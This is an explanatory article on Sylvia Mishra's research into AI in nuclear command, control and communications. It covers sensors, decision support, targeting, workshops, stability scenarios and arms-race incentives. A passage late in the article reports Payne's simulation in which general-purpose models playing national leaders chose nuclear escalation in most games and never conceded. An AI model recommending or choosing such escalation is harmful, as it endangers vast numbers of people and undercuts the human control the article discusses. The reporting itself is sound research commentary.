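# Sylvia Mishra on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

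## Sylvia Mishra's work and how nuclear command systems function

Sylvia Mishra is a nuclear weapons policy specialist who studies what happens when nuclear-armed states put artificial intelligence into the systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry their orders. She directs nuclear policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Her IST staff biography, *Sylvia Mishra*, also lists projects on crisis communications and nuclear risk reduction, and both subjects recur in her work on AI.

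Mishra's main claim is that AI is already part of nuclear command systems. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025), an interview about her research, she said it had long been there and was now "an unavoidable reality" in many of the capabilities that feed nuclear command, such as sensors that spot and track possible threats and software that searches intelligence for anomalies. If she is right, it is too late to debate whether to let AI in at all. She described the current dispute as being about how far integration should go and what counts as meaningful human control of nuclear weapons. States have not agreed on a definition of meaningful human control, but it roughly means control by a person who has the time, information and authority to refuse.

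Mishra's claim was about systems that supply information to nuclear command, not machines that decide on a launch, and she named no particular programme. Much of the detail is secret. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) set out where AI might be at work in the US system in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for an IST workshop, but acknowledged that they had relied on open literature and inferred part of the picture. The general claim is therefore plausible, but the extent of integration is a matter of informed guesswork.

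### From a warning to an order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and equipment that leaders rely on to learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send orders to nuclear forces. In the United States, it includes satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, radio transmitters, ordinary phone lines and the officers who run them. Mishra puts the total at about 204 systems. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, her IST colleagues Cortino and Murphy (2026) count over 250 components. The difference matters little, since "component" is a looser unit than "system" and both primers cite editions of the same Congressional Research Service briefing. It is also hard to say exactly what belongs to NC3, because most of the equipment also serves conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement.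 The same sensor may be used to detect a battlefield rocket and the start of a nuclear war.

The Pentagon divides nuclear command and control into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, decision-making, directing forces (stopping and disabling weapons as well as firing them) and managing forces (training, deploying and maintaining them). Cortino and Murphy warn that these functions will blur together in a crisis.

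If an adversary launches a missile at the United States, satellites detect the heat of its engines within minutes of liftoff. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it through the middle of its flight. According to Saltini and colleagues, the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent kinds of sensor have detected the threat, a rule called dual phenomenology. The alert goes to command centres, chiefly one inside the Pentagon, where senior officials check it against other sources. They report a credible threat to the President, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. That order travels as an Emergency Action Message to missile silos, bombers and submarines. Submarines are the hardest to reach because seawater blocks most radio waves, so very-low-frequency transmitters at about ten fixed sites send them continuous one-way broadcasts.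 If an attack destroys the ground stations, Navy aircraft can relay the message instead. An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in under thirty minutes, and all these steps must be completed in that time if the President is to act before it lands.

US planners call NC3 the "fourth leg" of the nuclear arsenal, alongside the triad of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. Mishra explains that Cold War planners realized the triad would be useless without a way to detect an attack, reach the leadership and issue an authorized order. The phrase slightly understates NC3's importance. The triad has three legs so that the country can lose one or two and still retaliate, but NC3 has no substitute. An enemy who disabled it completely would make all three legs unusable, which is why its messages have so many alternative routes.

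The system must also meet two demands. Forces must always be able to carry out a launch order from the President, whatever the damage around them, and no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without that order. Strategists call the first demand positive control and the second negative control; Cortino and Murphy use the shorthand "always/never". Steps that help with one can hurt the other. In 1961 the United States developed a missile that would broadcast launch codes if leaders could no longer transmit orders. This made retaliation more certain but added another route by which a launch code could reach a crew. Authentication has the reverse effect, since it keeps out false orders but gives damaged equipment another way to fail.

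The always/never formula does not rule out a genuine order based on false information, and much of the worry about AI concerns this possibility. Suppose the sensors report an attack that is not happening, the officers believe the report, and the President orders retaliation. If the forces obey, the rule has held, read literally, but a nuclear war has begun by mistake. NC3 therefore has to give the President accurate information as well as a working chain of command. Cortino and Murphy include both requirements in their definition, which calls for presidential decisions that are "both informed and executable". The uses of AI that Mishra describes mostly affect whether those decisions are informed.

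The United States built its nuclear command system in stages and never designed it as a whole. The United States and Canada finished a line of fifty-seven Arctic radar stations in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers, but by that year the Soviet Union had a missile the radars could not detect. New radars followed in 1961 and satellites in the 1970s, and the last significant upgrade came in the 1980s. Washington is now replacing many of the aircraft and satellites, and the new software that comes with them creates an opportunity to add AI. Saltini and colleagues point out that the old system has to keep running without interruption while the new one takes over, since a failure at any point would put the credibility of the deterrent in doubt.

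### How other states differ

Nuclear command systems differ between countries. Saltini and colleagues group Russia with the United States because both run vast Cold War systems, with hundreds of nodes on the ground, in the air and in space, each under a single decision-maker. China has a much simpler system and no old hardware, which they think allows it to deploy current technology quickly. India and Pakistan place authority in collective bodies. India's Nuclear Command Authority has a Political Council, which the prime minister chairs, and an Executive Council that supports it. In Pakistan, the prime minister leads the National Command Authority, while the Strategic Plans Division holds authority over nuclear matters in law and in practice. Both countries have less infrastructure and keep their command hubs close to the political centre, so losing one site could do more damage.

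If this is right, AI will pose different problems in different countries. American engineers have to fit new software into old, interlocking equipment, which is presumably less of a problem for Chinese engineers. India and Pakistan would have fewer independent stations against which to check a faulty tool at a central hub. But the comparison is a one-paragraph sketch that leaves out Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. It relies on an older synthesis by Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), who counted nine states with nuclear weapons and fourteen with NC3 systems. The remark about China concerns how easily it could adopt new technology, and is not evidence that Beijing has put AI into its nuclear command.

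### Several technologies at once: the 2021 reports

Mishra came to AI through a broader question about how new technologies affect nuclear policy. Before IST, she was the officer for new technology and nuclear weapons at the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London-based network of past, present and future European leaders. In 2020 the ELN had started a project on what it called technological complexity. Earlier research had looked at how individual technologies affect nuclear policy. The project aimed to assess them together, according to the ELN's *Nuclear and New Technologies*.

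In *Nuclear weapons decision-making under technological complexity* (March 2021), Kubiak, Mishra and Stacey asked how several new technologies acting together would affect a leader facing a nuclear decision. Katarzyna Kubiak was the chief editor, and Mishra and Graham Stacey, a retired British officer, were co-editors. They drew on an online workshop held in January 2021. The organisers listed nine participants as decision-makers, most of them former officials, including a former NATO supreme commander. The nine imagined themselves as the nuclear advisers of a Western democracy under attack from a nuclear-armed autocracy.

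The organisers chose six technologies (drones, space threats, cyber threats, deepfakes, AI and quantum technology) and used patent databases and five years of product announcements to build a worst-case scenario. In one version, an unknown group triggers a satellite collision, and the major powers lose much of their capability in space. They launch unproven drones to fill the gap, which leaves leaders with so much unfamiliar data that they need AI to sort it. Malware then manipulates the AI, and the drones lose their links and start acting on their own. The editors write that "complexity has defeated us" when the leaders try to talk to the other side and find several convincing versions of their opponent on the screen.

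In the scenario, leaders first use AI to cope with too much information, and it becomes dangerous because they already depend on it by the time someone tampers with it. A study of AI or cyber attack alone could easily miss this, which is why Kubiak and colleagues treated combined effects as "a distinct problem". Some participants also judged that the greatest risk of nuclear use came from misinterpretation or miscalculation rather than a deliberate strategic attack. None of this establishes how likely such a chain of events is. The participants were given a worst case as their starting point, and the editors offered the results as questions for research.

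The editors called the human in the loop the ultimate safety standard for any crisis. Under this principle, a person must act before a system's output takes effect. But the editors also accepted that unaided people will never match the speed of machines, for example during a cyber attack. They asked whether trying to exploit these technologies while keeping control of them might produce only an illusion of control, but did not answer the question.

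A larger workshop that March, with 78 participants on its first day, ran into the same difficulty. *New technologies, complexity, nuclear decision making and arms control* (Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey, 2021) recorded unanimous agreement that losing human control over nuclear decisions could be disastrous, but also a worry that people may be unable to keep up with the flow of information. Mishra is the first-named author, and the vocabulary is already close to that of her AI work, including automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it), shorter decision times and entanglement. Some participants wanted nuclear states to agree to shield nuclear decision-making from AI. Mishra, Kubiak and Stacey thought it nearly impossible to remove new technologies from the process and focused on limiting the harm, which is more or less the position Mishra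 took four years later.

The European Leadership Network (ELN) published a further report on 7 December 2021, after a September workshop for younger experts. Mishra's part in it is uncertain. Neither ELN's page for the report, *Emerging & disruptive technologies and nuclear weapons decision making* (2021), nor the summary of the same title from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a co-funder, names an author. A biography of Mishra on the foundation's website dates from her ELN years, which hints that she contributed but doesn't show how. The findings can therefore be attributed to the network, but not confidently to Mishra.

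The list included twelve risks and nine remedies. Among the risks were escalation that skips steps, technology that enters service too early, difficulty working out who carried out an attack, and an acute lack of knowledge about adversaries' technology. People may also not know whether they are in the loop, which deserves particular attention because a rule that a human must approve the output is worth little if that human cannot tell which choices a machine has already made.

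The remedies mostly concern people and communication. Governments should clarify their intentions, keep lines open, reduce bias, train a more diverse group of decision-makers and encourage companies to understand the security implications of what they invent. The participants also warned against assuming that everybody wants to reduce risks. This warning is in tension with several of the remedies, because open lines and declared intentions help most when both sides want to reduce risks. None of the remedies specifically covers testing an algorithm before a nuclear command relies on it.

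Mishra raised that omission herself in the IST interview, noting that the United States, China and Russia have no agreed way to test the robustness of algorithms in such critical systems. Her main concern in 2025 was a "race to the bottom", in which states adopt AI for military advantage while knowing little about how their rivals are adopting it. This echoed the 2021 worry about adversaries' unknown capabilities. With Saltini and Reiner, she again treated the parts of the system as tightly coupled, so that AI in one function affects the others. The work on crisis communications also has a precedent at ELN, where Kubiak and colleagues recommended a resilient communications system for world leaders and gave as their example CATALINK, a project of the institute Mishra later joined.

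The focus narrowed from six technologies to one, and from an imagined future to systems in service. In February 2026, the European Leadership Network (2026) was still studying the wider question of how emerging technologies' combined effects bear on nuclear decisions.

### Whose views are whose in the 2025 publications

Mishra's 2025 output mixes her own views with joint and institutional ones, so it is easy to credit her with too much. The July interview gives her own views, including her warnings about a race and about missing standards. However, its descriptions of strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting, the three functions where she expects the most AI, repeat the wording of the July 2025 primer almost exactly. The whole primer is joint work with Saltini and Reiner, so those descriptions are as much theirs as hers. Cortino and Murphy's 2026 primer is not her work.

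She also helped design the scenarios for the 10 April 2025 workshop, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes. The events in the scenarios were invented to prompt discussion, and the reactions to them are the participants' own.

The Institute for Security and Technology's statements can differ from Mishra's in emphasis. Its *Bridging the policy, military and technology fields* describes AI as "poised to seep into" nuclear command over time, in areas such as intelligence fusion and planning, whereas Mishra said it had long been there. Both can be true if she meant the older pattern-recognition software in sensors and the institute meant the "novel" AI that was the subject of its workshop, in which case they are using "AI" for rather different systems.

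## Where AI enters warning, decision support and targeting

Mishra's work on AI concentrates on three parts of nuclear command. Strategic warning detects and assesses a possible attack. Decision support combines incoming information to show leaders what is happening and what their options are. Adaptive targeting updates and reorders target lists as intelligence arrives. In her July 2025 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra said that she, Saltini and Reiner chose these subsystems because they expected them to take in the most AI and create the most risk, which made them the most consequential parts of the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps between finding a target and striking it.

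In the July primer, Saltini and colleagues rank the three uses a little differently, expecting AI to matter most in warning and decision support, with targeting secondary. They also write that AI could help communications by finding working routes for messages during an attack, but communications is not one of the three.

In the interview, Mishra described a specific danger for warning but not for decision support or targeting. If AI misreads a pattern, she argued, a state may see reason to use nuclear weapons to coerce an opponent, pre-empt an attack or retaliate. She had in mind false signs that an adversary had changed its doctrine or force posture, as well as false detections of a missile.

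### Following one suspected launch

When an infrared satellite detects a burst of heat over a foreign missile field, much of what follows is already automatic. Computers process the signal, and if the heat or the object's path exceeds a preset threshold, they generate an alert and classify it. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a second primer for the same workshop, call this rule-based AI, in which engineers write the conditions in advance and human operators validate the result. Machine learning could compare the signal with patterns in past data and separate threats from normal activity more quickly. Saltini and colleagues present this only as a potential use, and their source is a general survey of the technique.

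A different kind of sensor must then confirm the launch. This rule is called dual phenomenology. A satellite detects heat and a radar detects reflected radio waves, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Some radars already use algorithms to distinguish a warhead from the objects around it. Saltini and colleagues write that "we can assume" AI will combine the sensor readings to reduce false positives (warnings of attacks that are not happening) and confirm real threats sooner.

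Their glossary states the rule more loosely, requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone responds, but not before an alert goes out. Under that version, a single sensor's alert could already be influencing what the officers expect when the next reading arrives.

Once the tracks are in, the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the raw feeds and characterises the threat. Software works out each weapon's trajectory, likely point of impact and time of arrival, then checks the tracks against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. Other programs report the readiness of US forces without anyone having to ask each unit. AI could combine more kinds of data, faster, but the evidence that it will do so is often indirect. For example, Saltini and colleagues think the next version of a US Navy data link will probably use AI to combine data, based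 on the link's specifications and general official statements about modernisation. Its developer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI.

Software at U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the country's nuclear operations, and at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) already sets out leaders' possible responses and their consequences, and lets commanders run "what-if" simulations. AI could also recommend a course of action within moments. That would be a significant change, because AI would do part of the ranking that officers now do themselves. The evidence is firmer here than for the data link. In a 2024 speech published on STRATCOM's website, its commander, General Anthony Cotton, said the command was developing AI-enabled, "human-led" decision-support tools. Pre-programmed software composes the authenticated launch message only after the President orders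 a launch.

The attack may also change which targets matter. An AI tool could rank targets by threat, importance and location, reassign weapons, and revise the ranking after sensors assess the damage from a strike. It is hard to tell how much of this happens today. Saltini and colleagues write in the present tense that the system "automatically adjusts the target priority list", but they name no nuclear system that does so. They point to the wars in Ukraine and Israel, and to the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the essential functions of nuclear command. Planners can adapt without AI, so that phrase is weak evidence that AI does this today. In their account, officers would still review and approve every change before execution.

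Saltini and colleagues also cite OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons complex as evidence that advanced AI is already entering nuclear command. OpenAI has given researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia access to its reasoning models, and Anthropic has worked with the government to evaluate a model's performance and risks in the nuclear domain. This is weak evidence, since the laboratories design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network. The primer also says Anthropic's project began evaluating Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2024, but Anthropic released that model in February 2025, so either the date or the model looks wrong.

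### The tools, and the case of Pathfinder

Mishra and Reiner describe the AI used so far in nuclear command as narrow, meaning that each tool does one bounded task. The oldest kind follows written rules, as in missile warning. Expert systems are more elaborate and use an "inference engine" to apply stored specialist knowledge to each case. Machine learning instead finds patterns in data, and one routine use is predicting when equipment will fail. Computer vision searches satellite images for mobile launchers and submarines, although these images can show submarines only in port or near the surface. Language software scans diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for signs of rising tension. Predictive tools combine these signs with others, such as troop movements and supply lines, to estimate what an adversary will do next.

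Most of these descriptions don't name a nuclear system. The exception is Pathfinder, a program that NORAD uses to combine data from military, commercial and government sensors. According to Air Force Times' *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021), it can draw on more than 300 sensors. Operators previously kept the data in separate systems and shared much of it by telephone. Mike Brown, who led the Pentagon unit that helped build the prototype, said operators had about 12 minutes to judge whether an attack was coming through North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that".

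NORAD's own demonstration involved a much smaller threat. In 2015 a man landed a gyrocopter, a tiny one-person aircraft, near the US Capitol, and no single monitoring system had recognised it beforehand. When NORAD later fed that day's data into Pathfinder, the aircraft was easy to find. This is good evidence that fusion can recover a signal that separate systems miss. But the engineers knew the gyrocopter was there, and the commander who described the test did not say how many birds, balloons or private planes the software would also have flagged.

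The Pathfinder test also concerned air defence, and a slow aircraft near Washington is a very different problem from a ballistic missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine likewise compares Pathfinder with the command system for North American air defence. Host's *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort* reported broader plans to connect systems across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. Pathfinder therefore supports Mishra's claim that AI is used in capabilities that feed nuclear command, but it does not show machine learning deciding whether a missile attack is real. The program's future is also unclear, since Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform* describes NORAD's sister command moving to a different data-fusion system.

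Mishra and Reiner end with a list of limits. Engineers have yet to make AI that reliably withstands deliberate deception, works safely when communications degrade, or reasons in ways that people can trust. Armed forces change their doctrine and training slowly, and legal rules may hold back deployment. Military training data is scarce compared with commercial data, and adversaries will want to hack any important system. These points are all sensible, but the primer presents them as factors that could "delay or limit" AI's progress. It does not consider what happens if a state deploys the system anyway, and the list does not mention false alarms.

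### What STRATCOM said in 2025

Mishra and Reiner cite the written testimony that STRATCOM's commander gave a Senate subcommittee on 26 March 2025 as evidence that integration is speeding up. In *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*, Cotton (2025) wrote that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority, and that a person would stay in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, by contrast, did not mention AI and promised only new technology for displaying information and analysing data. Mishra and Reiner see the change to an explicit requirement as a "crucial shift".

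The language did change. The section on nuclear command in the previous year's testimony, Cotton (2024), does not mention AI. That testimony is a closer comparison than a policy review from seven years earlier, because it is the same kind of document by the same commander. But the change came before March 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* reports that Cotton made much the same case at a 2024 intelligence conference.

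It is less clear whether practice has shifted as far, because Cotton's testimony is better evidence of what STRATCOM intends than of what it has installed. He wrote of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear systems architecture and said he needed more data scientists, which suggests that adoption was at an early stage. Part of the passage concerns cybersecurity, where AI would help detect intruders on the network. Saltini and colleagues also quote him as calling AI "central" to modernization, but the word does not appear in that passage.

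His promise about people is broad if he meant it literally, because "informing" the President includes warning and decision support as well as the launch order. Other officers have left more room for automation. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that officers at a 2025 symposium want humans in "or at least on the loop". A person on the loop supervises a system that can proceed without waiting for approval.

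### False alarms and shared mistakes

A warning system can also miss real attacks, which are called false negatives. Lowering the threshold for an alert reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. The case for AI in warning is that a better detector can reduce both, but AI also risks making the two sensors less independent of each other.

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real system. Suppose that sensors observe 10,000 harmless events a year, such as rocket tests, fires and odd reflections, and that one sensor mistakes 0.1% of them for an attack:

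- With that sensor alone, there are 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false alerts a year.
- If a second sensor has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent, both are wrong about the same event 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.01 times a year, or once a century.
- If both rely on shared software, and the second errs in 10% of the cases where the first does, the figure is 10 × 0.1 = 1 a year.

The shared software has made false confirmation a hundred times more common, even though neither sensor has become less accurate. Greater accuracy may not offset this increase. If the new software cut each sensor's error rate tenfold but left the same 10% overlap, there would be 0.1 false confirmations a year, still ten times as many as with the older, independent pair.

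Real attacks are also very rare. Suppose the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year and the sensors never miss it. Even with two independent sensors, only about one confirmed alert in eleven would be genuine, and with the shared software, only about one in a thousand. Officers would have good reason to doubt a confirmed alert and look for other evidence, such as a political crisis.

As Saltini and colleagues describe it, dual phenomenology applies to sensors but not to the software that interprets their data. A state could keep its satellites and radars separate, run the data from both through one model, and still comply. Matching results on two screens can look like confirmation even when the same software produced both. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar worry, that AI across the nuclear enterprise may create false confidence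 in the information leaders see.

The example assumes constant error rates, but they may change in a crisis. AI systems are often brittle, which means they do well on familiar inputs and fail abruptly on unfamiliar ones. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI often needs retraining when its surroundings change. In a nuclear crisis, those surroundings would change a great deal. Forces would be moving, adversaries would be jamming sensors and feeding them false signals, and some sensors might already have been destroyed.

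There is almost no data for training warning software on what would be its hardest task, telling a missile test from a nuclear first strike. Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that the world has about eighty years of experience with nuclear weapons but no case of their use in a crisis between great powers. Developers can train software to recognise a launch because they have recordings of real missile tests, but they have no recording of a first strike.

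The same shortage limits testing. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless event in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 typical harmless events in a row without a false alarm, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Ordinary life supplies enough harmless events for this test, but showing with the same confidence that the detector misses fewer than one attack in a thousand would take about 3,000 attacks. Engineers have to simulate those, so the result can be no more reliable than the simulation.

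### General-purpose AI

Mishra and Reiner argue that expert systems suit nuclear command because they are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. They also write that expert systems use machine learning and improve with experience, which is hard to reconcile with determinism. A traditional expert system applies fixed rules that engineers can inspect and test. If a system keeps learning in service, it may later give a different output for the same input, so earlier tests are no longer reliable evidence of how it will behave. Freezing the system after training would restore determinism, but that is a much weaker guarantee than the primer suggests, because engineers might still be unable to explain the system's answers, and it could repeat the same mistake every time it received the same input.

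The primer's other limit on scope soon became outdated. Mishra and Reiner set aside artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could match people at most intellectual work, and asked the workshop to consider only narrow AI. Yet their introduction describes "flexible, generalized, and agentic tools", which are already broader than narrow AI, and predicts that within four or five years teams of AI agents will carry out long chains of reasoning. As of December 2026, general-purpose agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a good part of the forecast came true in civilian software in little more than a year.

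This does not mean that any government has given such agents a role in nuclear command. But the primer's catalogue of separate tools now looks dated, because one general model can read reports, interpret images and draft plans. If a command used the same model for all three tasks, the shared-software problem would affect every stage from the first warning to the list of targets.

Payne, of King's College London, has tested how general-purpose models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the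 announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that escalated them further.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower step that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

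GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. This is the most relevant result for decision support, because a missile warning always comes with a deadline. A model that seemed restrained in tests without a time limit might recommend something quite different with only minutes left.

The 95% figure needs more caution. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so the rules rewarded escalation. No humans played under the same rules for comparison. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding, and that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that contained them. Newer models have since replaced all three models. The models also played leaders, whereas the tools STRATCOM describes would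 advise leaders, and Payne writes that "no one proposes" letting language models make nuclear decisions.

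## Four scenarios for AI and nuclear stability

On 10 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) gathered more than 60 people in Washington to discuss how new AI in nuclear command systems could change strategic stability over the next five years. Strategic stability means that no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race for an advantage. General Robert Kehler, a former commander of US Strategic Command, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio gave opening remarks. IST lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir among the organisations that took part.

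Much of the subject is classified, so the participants discussed four imaginary worlds instead. Mishra designed the workshop with Christian Steins, Philip Reiner and Doug Randall. The Institute for Security and Technology elsewhere credits the scenarios only to Mishra, Reiner and Randall.

The team started with two uncertainties: how far states will integrate AI into nuclear command, and what international norms and agreements will govern it. Rating each as high or low gives four combinations, and three of the team's scenarios match these. The fourth combination is little AI and few rules, but the team instead wrote a scenario in which some states adopt AI aggressively and others hold back. The missing combination may have been the closest to reality in 2025, at least for the newest AI, which IST expected to enter nuclear command only gradually.

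### The four worlds

In the AI Stability Zone, states use AI heavily, under strict rules, to help monitor threats, plan, weigh decisions and manage forces. AI "hallucinations", or confident false outputs, have nearly caused nuclear use in Ukraine and Taiwan, and these near misses lead the United States and China to propose a joint declaration. Every nuclear-armed state signs except Israel and North Korea, whose leader offers similar assurances in a speech. A human must stay in the loop at every stage, and AI may not alter or recommend target lists on its own. The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the powers cooperating in other areas too. Some strategists in this scenario also doubt that human oversight would survive a crisis that left leaders only minutes to decide.

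The rules have other gaps. They allow AI to help commanders refine their "response options" but ban it from recommending targets. A nuclear response option is largely a choice of targets, so the ban would be hard to apply. States in this scenario also use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. These could show that a declared program ran as promised, but not that a state had no undeclared program.

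The AI Arms Race scenario has the same heavy use of AI and no agreed controls. Software revises target lists in real time and influences decisions about readiness and deployment, while human oversight is mostly nominal. Governments deliberately keep their doctrine vague. Rivals hack each other's systems, and a false classification can lead to escalation before anyone intervenes. The authors suggest that the real danger may be "a world in which no one fully understands how war might begin".

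Under Human-Controlled Stability, states keep their old hardware, limit AI to supporting tasks such as logistics, maintenance and route planning, and have adopted declarations and reporting mechanisms. But each state defines a "critical function" for itself, some hedge with secret research, and AI may already be present through intelligence filtering or cyber defence. This last weakness resembles Mishra's claim that AI is already part of real nuclear command systems. If she was right, states would have to remove some existing AI to reach this scenario.

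In the Asymmetric Instability scenario, the United States and China are cautious, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea use AI in early warning and even target selection, often with little human oversight. These three states' systems are brittle and have already produced false alarms. International forums try to set rules, but the three refuse to take part seriously. The cautious states then have to choose between staying vulnerable and joining the AI race.

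The scenarios mention real leaders and real conflicts, but the near-misses are fictional, and so is the choice of Russia, Pakistan and North Korea as the reckless powers. Near-misses bring states together in the first and third scenarios and change nothing in the fourth. Because the authors chose these outcomes, the exercise can't show whether a real accident would lead to rules.

The organisers first asked participants to describe their world in a sentence and list the eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 to produce it. This is a good way to identify what to watch for but a poor way to judge likelihood, because added detail tends to make a story feel more plausible even though every extra step makes it less probable. If a world needs eight events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 17% (0.8^8). The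 organisers didn't ask for probabilities. Their last question was which issues most needed an answer.

### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

A state that keeps AI out of nuclear command altogether could still make nuclear war more likely by using AI in its conventional forces. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that this use may shorten the time for decisions and that opaque recommendations may push leaders towards action. Autonomous weapons could also threaten a country's second-strike forces, which it relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

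The entanglement of conventional and nuclear equipment makes this worse. Suppose one country disables a rival's satellite to blind its conventional forces, and the satellite also relays warnings of nuclear attack. The rival has lost part of its warning system and can't tell whether that was the aim. It might disperse its missiles as a precaution, which the first country could mistake for preparations to launch. Cortino and Murphy describe a similar risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, which a government could mistake for an attack on its nuclear capabilities and blame on the wrong state.

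In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, an earlier IST study that Mishra did not co-write, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) saw potential for the next generation of nuclear networks to merge further with conventional ones. The rules could also become harder to apply. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey, Saalman (2026) points out that the United States calls for "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over conventional force. It isn't obvious which standard covers an aircraft that can carry both kinds of weapon.

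A recent example of entanglement in combat came in May 2025, when India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Both countries took steps to avoid escalation, which shows that such strikes need not lead to nuclear use. But SIPRI's account does not mention AI, so it offers little evidence of what would happen if software shortened the time for decisions about escalation.

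### The race to the bottom

Mishra told the Institute for Security and Technology that she feared a race to the bottom because states were adopting AI in a "sporadic and diffused manner", without common standards. She did not set out the incentive in detail, but it probably works like this:

1. A government concludes that AI would give it faster warning or better targeting, or fears that a rival already has this advantage.
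2. It cannot check. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't inspect software.
3. It considers falling behind more dangerous than deploying too early, so it plans for the worst.
4. Thorough testing is slow, and the easiest way to catch up is to do less of it.
5. The rival hears hints of the programme and reasons in the same way.

The "bottom" refers to safety standards. Both governments may end up with systems that neither would have chosen if it had known what the other was doing.

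A simple model helps show when one side's restraint can last. Let *c* be the expected harm from accidents if a state deploys a poorly tested system, *d* the harm from lacking that system when its rival has it, and *p* the probability that the rival deploys it. The expected harm is *p* × *d* from holding back and *c* from deploying, so restraint is the better choice as long as *p* is less than *c*/*d*. If falling behind is five times as harmful as the accidents, a state should hold back only while it puts the chance of its rival deploying below 20%. Secrecy could easily push its estimate above that, even if the rival is holding back too.

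The model leaves out any benefit from being the only state with the system. If that benefit and *d* were both larger than *c*, deploying would be the better choice whatever the rival did, so reassurance would not remove the incentive to deploy.

But falling behind in AI for missile warning may do little harm. If Russia's software mistakes a harmless rocket for an attack, similar software in the United States does nothing to protect Americans and adds a second source of false alarms. Falling behind does much more harm if a rival's AI can find the submarines and mobile launchers that a country needs for retaliation. Even then, the country doesn't have to put AI into its own nuclear command. Saalman cites a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that suggested strengthening missile silos and deceiving the enemy's sensors. If measures like these reduced the harm from falling behind to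 1.25 times the harm from the accidents, the threshold in the model would rise from 20% to 80%. The fourth scenario leaves out such measures because it offers only a choice between vulnerability and joining the race.

In the Tsinghua report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng also warned that an arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI, and that countermeasures might deepen the suspicion between them. Their argument, made from the Chinese side, is close to the one Mishra made seven years later.

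Distrust of AI and slow military purchasing also hold back the race. After the April workshop, Reiner reported that the people who run nuclear command systems were reluctant to add powerful new tools because they distrusted the tools and doubted the quality of the data. He also said that military purchasing could not keep up with innovation. In the tabletop exercise that Wehsener and colleagues ran, players trusted human advice more than advice from machines. All this may delay adoption in the United States, but a rival who can't see it won't be reassured.

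### What SIPRI found in 2026

SIPRI's work supports parts of Mishra's account. Saalman lists Chinese radars, early-warning platforms, bombers and missiles that appear to use AI. She also lists American uses, such as diagnostics for nuclear command equipment and maintenance planning for B-52 bombers. She drew on technical, media and industry reports as well as official documents. Many of the systems are nuclear-related but not part of nuclear command. Her survey is still better evidence about China than IST's brief remark that the country could adopt new technology quickly.

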